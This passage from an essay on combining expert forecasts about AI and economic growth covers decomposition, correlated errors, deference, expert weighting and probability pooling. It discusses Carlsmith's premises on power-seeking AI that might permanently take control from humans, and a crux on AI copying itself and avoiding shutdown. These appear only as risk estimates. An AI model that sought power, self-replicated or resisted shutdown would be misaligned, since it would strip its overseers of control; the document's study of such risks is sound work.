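or twice as much. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method at all. That goes too far, since the multiplication is correct if every stage is necessary and every probability assumes the earlier stages. The opposite mistake is possible too. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns against making an event seem likely by listing many ways it could happen. Five independent routes to explosive growth, each with a 10 percent chance, add up to a 41 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If they are really five descriptions of the same route, the chance is still 10 percent.

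### Correlated parts and missing links

Dividing the parts of a forecast among specialists makes it harder to allow for correlations. Suppose explosive growth requires AI that can do office work, physical work and scientific research, and a specialist in each gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do that work by 2040. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 12.5 percent, but this assumes they are independent.

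But all three may depend on whether recent progress in machine learning continues, which we can suppose has a 50 percent chance.

| | Office work | Physical work | Research | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress continues | 90% | 80% | 80% | 57.6% |
| Progress stalls | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% | 29% |

The right answer is 29 percent, more than twice the product, although every specialist was correct about their own subject. To get 29 percent by multiplication, the forecaster would have to ask the robotics specialist how likely it is that AI can do physical work *assuming that it can already do office work*, which is 74 percent. That question is partly about machine learning in general, which a robotics specialist may know no more about than the others do. No specialist is responsible for how the parts depend on each other, so the forecaster has to judge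 that or find someone who can.

Multiplying quantities has the same problem. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that if two parts are both 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). Three of the four numbers in Acemoglu's calculation depend on how good AI is. If AI improves faster than Acemoglu assumed and all three should be 1.5 times as large, the productivity gain would be 3.4 times as large, or about 2.4 percent instead of 0.7 percent.

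One person who estimates every part of a forecast may still combine the parts badly, as some AI experts did in the survey by Karger and colleagues. Several specialists may also mean different things by the same words. An engineer who says AI will do "most office work" may mean day-long tasks with checkable results, while an economist imagines software that can replace a department. Giving the specialists the same detailed scenarios, like those in that survey, reduces this risk.

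### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote a report on the danger of AI systems that seek power against people's wishes. He divided the argument into six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it, and multiplied his probabilities for them. Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to review the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, funded the project. The table uses the figures in Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

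| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people will be able to build AI that plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | 80% |
| There will be strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Making such systems safe will be much harder than making unsafe ones that look useful | 40% | 58% |
| Some of them will seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
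| They will permanently take control from nearly all humans | 40% | 5% |
| That would be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' overall answer was about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. They may have avoided probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent for those premises, as Yudkowsky would expect. But a group's medians need not multiply to its median overall answer, even if every member is consistent, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

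Splitting the question was more useful for finding where the forecasters disagreed. The superforecasters gave the first three premises together a 42 percent chance, twice Carlsmith's 21 percent. They were more worried than he was that people would build AI that was hard to make safe, but far less worried overall, because they thought such AI would probably do limited damage and almost certainly not take control. Someone who saw only the final figures, 5 percent for Carlsmith and 1 percent for the superforecasters, might have guessed that the superforecasters doubted AI's abilities.

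The premises also call for different kinds of expertise. Carlsmith considers the last one mostly an ethical question, on which a good forecasting record is little help, so he was less inclined to defer to the superforecasters there. Replacing their answer to that premise with his would raise the product of all six from 0.2 to 0.5 percent. That is still a tenth of Carlsmith's estimate, so most of the disagreement is about whether AI could take control. No specialist has all the knowledge of AI, security and politics needed to answer that.

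The wording of a premise can matter as much as who answers it. The superforecasters gave an 80 percent chance that the AI in the first premise would be possible by 2070, but only a 40 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by then. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith wasn't sure the difference was enough to explain the gap.

### Asking opponents what would change their minds

Another way to break a disagreement into parts is to ask opponents to find the smaller questions that divide them. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics about the danger from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to one another. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the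 typical concerned participant 31.

At the start of the project, the median concerned participant gave a 25 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1 percent. At the end, the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Some participants who lowered their estimates gave reasons unrelated to the project, such as policymakers' growing attention to AI. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

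The participants looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100 the most. To measure a crux, the researchers asked people for their estimate if the answer turned out to be yes and if it turned out to be no. For example, a concerned person who gives a 25 percent chance of catastrophe might see a 20 percent chance of some reassuring event. They might lower their estimate to 6.2 percent if it happened and raise it to 29.7 percent if it didn't. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal today's estimate:

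0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5 percent. The economic effects of AI and many measures of its abilities were weaker cruxes.

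Several questions together might close more of the gap than one question does. Nobody knows how much more, because the researchers didn't ask how the answers were correlated. If an AI that copies itself is also likely to write and deploy other AI systems, learning about both would help a forecaster little more than learning about one.

The groups nearly agreed on whether AI would become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically important fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected it in 2450. Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on arguments with many steps, whereas sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help to predict anything.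 Splitting the question into parts therefore may not persuade someone who doubts that the parts can be combined into a useful forecast.

### Causes, forecasts and values

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to sort disagreements by type instead of by discipline. They broke guests' arguments about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast into premises, which could be current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions or value judgments. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for contradictions between their arguments.

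In arguments about whether AI threatens human existence, claims about cause and effect accounted for 40 percent of the basic disagreements, forecasts for 26 percent and value judgments for 11 percent. In arguments about jobs, forecasts accounted for 48 percent, causes for 38 percent and values for 7 percent. Values made up about a third of the disagreements in arguments about AI companions, although that sample was small.

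The podcast guests disagreed much less about current facts than about what causes what. Koçak and colleagues found that about a third of the causal premises were unstated, compared with a tenth of the factual ones. The researchers had to infer the missing premises, and podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts. Still, two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. An economist and an engineer may each supply a carefully researched number, yet both leave out the assumption that connects the two numbers.

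Sorting premises by type can also show which parts of a dispute belong in a forecast. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the gains would be widely shared and whether displaced workers would recover without government help. Those are questions for economists. They also disagreed about whether the change would be desirable overall and whether it called for urgent action. A forecaster can predict employment without settling the last two questions, but needs to know how voters would answer them to judge whether governments will restrict AI.

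## Which rules of deference hold up, and how do they become weights?

The specialists on each part of a forecast still disagree, so a forecaster who wants one number has to decide how much weight to give each answer. Some writers advise counting everyone equally, and others advise reading the arguments and ignoring who holds them.

### Counting everyone equally

Lewis, who works on biological risks, proposes the most demanding rule in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). Under this rule, a person's own opinion should count, on nearly every question, for no more than that of one other equally well-placed person. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed everything they can see. Adam is 80 percent sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. A stranger who knows only this should say 60 percent. Adam knows as much about their relative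 skill as the stranger does, so he should also say 60 percent. If he then moves back towards 80 because the leaves look convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since they already went into his 80.

Averaging also cancels out independent mistakes, so the average of 10 guesses has about a third of the error of a typical guess, and the average of 100 has a tenth. Lewis's rule of thumb is to believe the group best placed to answer if its members agree, and to have little confidence in any answer if they don't. Lewis would answer the common objection that experts are biased by asking why the objectors are any less so, since an amateur economist can share the professionals' ideology without their training.

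It can be hard to tell which group is best placed to judge. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether there would soon be explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. Experts on explosives would mostly have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Growth economists might be like the explosives experts, with long experience of a kind of economy that AI could end. In another of Lewis's examples, astronomers wrongly thought space travel infeasible, and AI researchers might be like them. The astronomers agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration a spacecraft needed, but they didn't know whether anyone could build a rocket that produced it.

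The astronomers' mistake suggests a milder rule, which Lewis calls being "immodest only for the web of belief, but modest for the weights". Forecasters decide for themselves how the parts of a question fit together, then take the number for each part from experts on that part. This rule is the most useful one for transformative AI because no group knows all the parts.

Most philosophers who study disagreement reject the strong rule, so anyone who follows it should apparently drop it. Lewis admits this problem and makes an exception for the rule itself, which is not very satisfying. In practice, deference also makes people's opinions less useful to others who want to average them.

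Suppose Adam says 80 percent, and Beatrice, who would have said 40, moves to 60 after hearing him. Charlie, who would also have said 40, now hears 80 and 60. The average of the three original opinions is 53 percent, but the average of 80, 60 and 40 is 60, because Adam's opinion counts one and a half times. A reader's comment under *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes simulations of a crowd guessing a cow's weight one after another, with each person mixing their own guess with the crowd's average so far. The more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the right answer. If everyone gives the crowd's average half the weight, 100 people end up about as accurate as 42 people who guess independently.

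Lewis's remedy is to keep two numbers, one based on your own reading of the evidence and one that also accounts for other people's opinions. The first is more useful to publish, and the second is the one to act on. Surveys usually collect the second. Karger and colleagues asked for all-things-considered forecasts, so an economist's 14 percent chance of rapid AI progress may already include what they have heard from AI researchers. This could partly explain why the two professions gave such similar probabilities, and it makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

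### Reading the arguments, or following one person

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Timelines* (2021) that there is no field of AI forecasting to defer to. Unlike climate science and election forecasting, which have their own methods, data and critics, transformative AI had only a few long reports, including those by Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson. He noted that specialists had reviewed these reports and that the reports' conclusions contradicted no expert consensus. After reading them, he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He also thought that people who waited for a consensus might wait too long.

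The same small circle wrote, funded and discussed those reports, so someone who read all three had not heard three independent opinions. Cotra set the gains in training efficiency far too low, despite expert review. More people forecast AI now than in 2021, so a reader has more forecasters to defer to. But Sarma and colleagues still find too few resolved forecasts to show who is well calibrated. They add that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. So one person's conclusion after careful reading is noisy evidence, however good the arguments are.

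Lewis has advice for people who have no peers on a question. Lewis may have been the world's leading expert on how many years of healthy life a doctor adds over a career, simply because almost nobody else had tried to estimate it. Lewis still checked the estimate against the broader consensus that medicine played a minor part in improving human health, and asked whether many equally reasonable people would have accepted the method. They probably would not have, so Lewis became less confident. Someone who has built a private model of AI and growth can run the same checks and adjust their confidence accordingly.

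People who read the arguments sometimes adopt the view of whoever argued best. Ben Garfinkel examined one case in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who criticizes multiplying the probabilities of many stages, thinks AI is very likely to destroy humanity, and his confidence has influenced many others. Garfinkel pointed to Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, no later than 2010, and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

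Critics replied that Garfinkel had picked out Yudkowsky's failures, some from when he was about 20, and left out his early conviction that AI would matter a great deal. Garfinkel acknowledged that the list was selective. The list is a good reason not to adopt one person's estimate whole, but judging how much weight that estimate deserves would take the complete record. Lewis thinks that even the best contrarians are wrong more often than not, though they are right more often than chance. When one of them attacks a consensus, a listener should become somewhat less sure of the consensus without switching sides.

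### Weights from test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a method that weights experts by their answers to test questions. Public agencies have used it on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. The experts answer the questions of interest along with a set of test questions, often ten or more, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which the true value should fall below 5, 50 and 95 percent of the time, respectively.

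Over 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. Expert A has exactly this pattern. Expert B has four, six, six and four, so B's ranges contain only 12 of the 20 true values when they should contain 18. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. It is 1 for A and about 0.006 for B. The method then multiplies it by a score for how narrow the ranges are:

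weight = calibration score × information score

An expert whose calibration score falls below a cutoff, such as 0.05, gets no weight, so B would get none even with ranges much narrower than A's. Cooke wanted to stop people from gaining influence by sounding precise.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, compared Cooke's method, which weights experts by their answers to test questions, with equal weighting in 33 studies. Cooke's weights did better in 32 of them when scored on the same questions used to set the weights. Because that comparison favours Cooke's weights, Colson and Cooke also set the weights with 80 percent of the test questions and scored the results on the rest. Cooke's weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Their ranges were much narrower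 than those from equal weighting, though somewhat less well calibrated. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, had earlier found no reliable advantage in a smaller set of studies when he left out one question at a time. Cooke invented the method he was testing, but his and Colson's comparison also covers more studies than Clemen's.

Weights matter little when experts are about equally good. Suppose two experts make independent errors with standard deviations of 2 and 2.5 points. Compared with equal weights, the best weights, 61 and 39 percent, reduce the error of their average from 1.60 points to 1.56. If the second expert's errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, the best weights reduce it from 3.2 to 1.9. Most of the benefit comes from finding the people who are badly wrong, which a handful of test questions can do, though ranking the good ones takes far more.

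For AI, organisers could test forecasters on next year's test scores for AI systems, AI companies' revenue or the share of firms using AI. The answers would be relevant to forecasts of AI's abilities in the near future, but much less relevant to forecasts of economic growth under very capable AI, because there are no past cases to ask about. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of risks in 2100.

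When no scores are available, people fall back on credentials. Rank, citations and reputation were weak guides in experiments that tested them, so they are better for choosing a group than for ranking its members. A professor of growth economics belongs in a group asked about growth, but there is little reason to give a Nobel laureate triple weight.

Superforecasters do have scored track records, which are a reason to rely on them to turn mixed evidence into a probability. But a good record doesn't give them technical knowledge, as their 2022 AI forecasts showed, so they are most useful after they have read the specialists' views.

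### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Even with equal weights, two people can average the same forecasts and get different answers. Suppose an AI researcher gives explosive growth a 50 percent chance and an economist gives it 1 percent. The average of the probabilities is 25.5 percent. The other common method converts each probability *p* to odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together and takes the square root (for *n* people, the *n*th root):

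pooled odds = √(1 × 0.0101) = 0.10, or a probability of 9.1 percent

Averaging probabilities makes sense if one of the two people has the right picture of the world and the forecaster can't tell which. There is then a 50 percent chance that the researcher is right, in which case explosive growth has even odds, and that alone gives 25 percent. Averaging odds makes more sense if both people see part of the same evidence and each misjudges it somewhat. It also handles news consistently, because if a discovery triples everyone's odds, the pooled odds triple too, while the odds implied by the average probability generally don't.

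Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that averaging odds was more accurate than averaging probabilities on forecasts from the tournament that produced the superforecasters. Pushing the result further from 50 percent improved accuracy again, because each person knew something the others didn't. If several people have independent reasons for thinking an event is 70 percent likely, someone who knew all their reasons might say 85 percent. That adjustment is risky for AI, where most experts have read the same papers.

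Averaging odds is sensitive to differences between very low probabilities, which people judge poorly. Hardly anyone can tell a one in a thousand chance from a one in a hundred thousand chance, yet if the economist said 0.001 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the pooled figure with the researcher's 50 percent would fall from 3.1 percent to 0.3 percent. The average of the probabilities would stay at about 25 percent. A forecaster can calculate both, and a large gap between them is a sign that the experts disagree too much for one number to represent them.

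Forecasts of quantities raise a similar choice. Karger and colleagues asked economists what growth rate had only a 10 percent chance of being exceeded in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress. The median answer was 7 percent. When the researchers merged the economists' full distributions into one, the figure was 8.4 percent, because the merged distribution also includes the disagreement between economists. They used the medians for their main results and cited research suggesting that this kind of averaging may be more accurate. Anyone who needs the chance of an extreme outcome should also look at the merged distribution, because a median leaves out the few people who expect one.

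### Why a hundred experts may count as three

Pooling formulas ignore the errors that experts share. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is *c*, then *n* of them are worth as much as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, ten experts are worth 2.7 and a hundred are worth 3.3, and no number of experts is worth more than 3.3.

The survey by Karger and colleagues had 69 economists and 52 AI experts, so counting each person equally gives the economists 57 percent of the weight. But if errors within each profession have a correlation of 0.3, each group is equivalent to about 3.2 independent people, and the two should get nearly equal weight. A few people who had worked from different evidence, such as hospital managers who had tried to install AI, could add more to the forecast than another hundred economists.

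Nobody has measured these correlations for long-range AI forecasts, so 0.3 is only an illustration. A forecaster can at least look for obvious overlap. Several of the low growth forecasts reuse one or more of Acemoglu's inputs, and several of the high ones start from the same growth theory, so each set should count as little more than one forecast.

### A worked example

Suppose that US growth in the late 2040s will be 2.4 percent a year unless AI makes rapid progress, in which case it will be *g*. If *p* is the chance of rapid progress, then

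expected growth = 2.4 + *p* × (*g* − 2.4)

The 2.4 percent figure is roughly the recent average. It is also what the economists' answers imply for the other two scenarios combined, since their medians were 2.0 percent under slow progress and 2.8 percent under moderate progress, which they thought somewhat more likely.

For *p*, economists in the main survey gave an average of 14 percent, and AI experts on the LEAP panel gave a median of 23 percent in February 2026. That 23 percent is a real probability, unlike the misreported 23 percent in LEAP's first report. For *g*, the main survey's medians were 3.5 percent among economists and 5.3 percent among AI experts. The last row of the table sets *g* to 30 percent, the rate that defines explosive growth.

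| Growth after rapid progress (*g*) | Expected growth if *p* = 14% | Expected growth if *p* = 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (economists) | 2.55% | 2.65% |
| 5.3% (AI experts) | 2.81% | 3.07% |
| 30% (explosive growth) | 6.3% | 8.7% |

In the first two rows, switching from the economists' *g* to the AI experts' adds 0.26 or 0.41 points, while changing *p* adds only 0.10 or 0.26. The forecaster should therefore spend more time on what AI would do to the economy than on how likely rapid progress is. For someone who already expects 30 percent growth, the same change in *p* adds 2.5 points, so the chance of rapid progress becomes the important question. The largest gap, between the second and third rows, also comes from *g*.

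The formula roughly reproduces the forecasts people gave when no scenario was attached. With the economists' numbers it gives 2.55 percent, and their median forecast was 2.5 percent. With the AI experts' average *p* of 16 percent it gives 2.9 percent, and their median forecast was 3.0 percent.

These inputs are mostly medians, but the formula needs means. A few very high forecasts raise a mean without moving the median. If 34 superforecasters said 2.5 percent and one said 32, the median would be 2.5 and the mean 3.3. A quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10 percent or more after rapid progress, so their mean for *g* is probably well above 5.3.

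Expected growth can also mislead when the possible outcomes are far apart. With a 14 percent chance of 30 percent growth, the table gives expected growth of 6.3 percent, a rate nobody in the example expects. Growing at that rate for ten years would make the economy 1.8 times as large. But the two possible outcomes are an economy 1.3 times as large and one 13.8 times as large, and their probability-weighted average is 3.0 times. Reporting an 86 percent chance of the smaller economy and a 14 percent chance of the larger one is more informative.

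The dates don't match perfectly either. Both values of *p* describe AI at the end of 2030, but AI that arrived in 2038 would also affect growth in the late 2040s. LEAP's more recent answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2050. With that as *p*, expected growth would be 2.8 percent using the economists' *g* and 3.6 percent using the AI experts'.

### A procedure for a forecaster

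The steps below use the same example.

1. Write the forecast as a formula with a few inputs, and define each input so precisely that an engineer and an economist would mean the same thing by it. Check that the dates match.

2. For each input, choose the groups equipped to supply it. Engineers, people who do the jobs and practised forecasters can estimate *p*, and economists are best placed on *g*, with engineers to say what the AI in the scenario could do. Ask people for their own view before they hear anyone else's.

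3. Combine the answers within each group, then combine the groups, and treat forecasts that share a source as one. Averaging 14 and 23 percent gives 18.5 percent for *p*. Averaging the odds gives 18.1, so the method doesn't matter much.

4. Start with equal weights. Depart from them if a group has a better scored record on similar questions, if the question is much closer to its field, or if it has a bias of uncertain size. Keep the departure modest, such as two to one. Giving economists twice the weight of AI experts on *g* makes it 4.1 percent, and expected growth is then 2.7 percent.

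5. Give extreme outcomes their own probability, because medians hide them. Most economists in the survey would put the chance of 30 percent growth after rapid progress below one in ten, and Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of explosive growth after widespread automation. One in ten is a cautious figure between them. It raises *g* to 6.7 percent and expected growth to 3.2. The chance of explosive growth in the late 2040s is then 18.5 percent × 10 percent, or about 2 percent.

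6. Change one input at a time and see how far the answer moves. In this example, moving *p* from 14 to 23 percent raises expected growth from 3.0 to 3.4. Moving the chance of 30 percent growth from 5 to 20 percent raises it from 3.0 to 3.7, so that input deserves the most attention.

7. Write down what your own reading of the arguments suggests, then count it as one more opinion. If you know something the experts don't, show it to some of them and see whether they change their minds. Lewis recommends this test because most people who think they have decisive new evidence are wrong about it. Keep both numbers, your own and the combined one, with the date, so that you can score them later.
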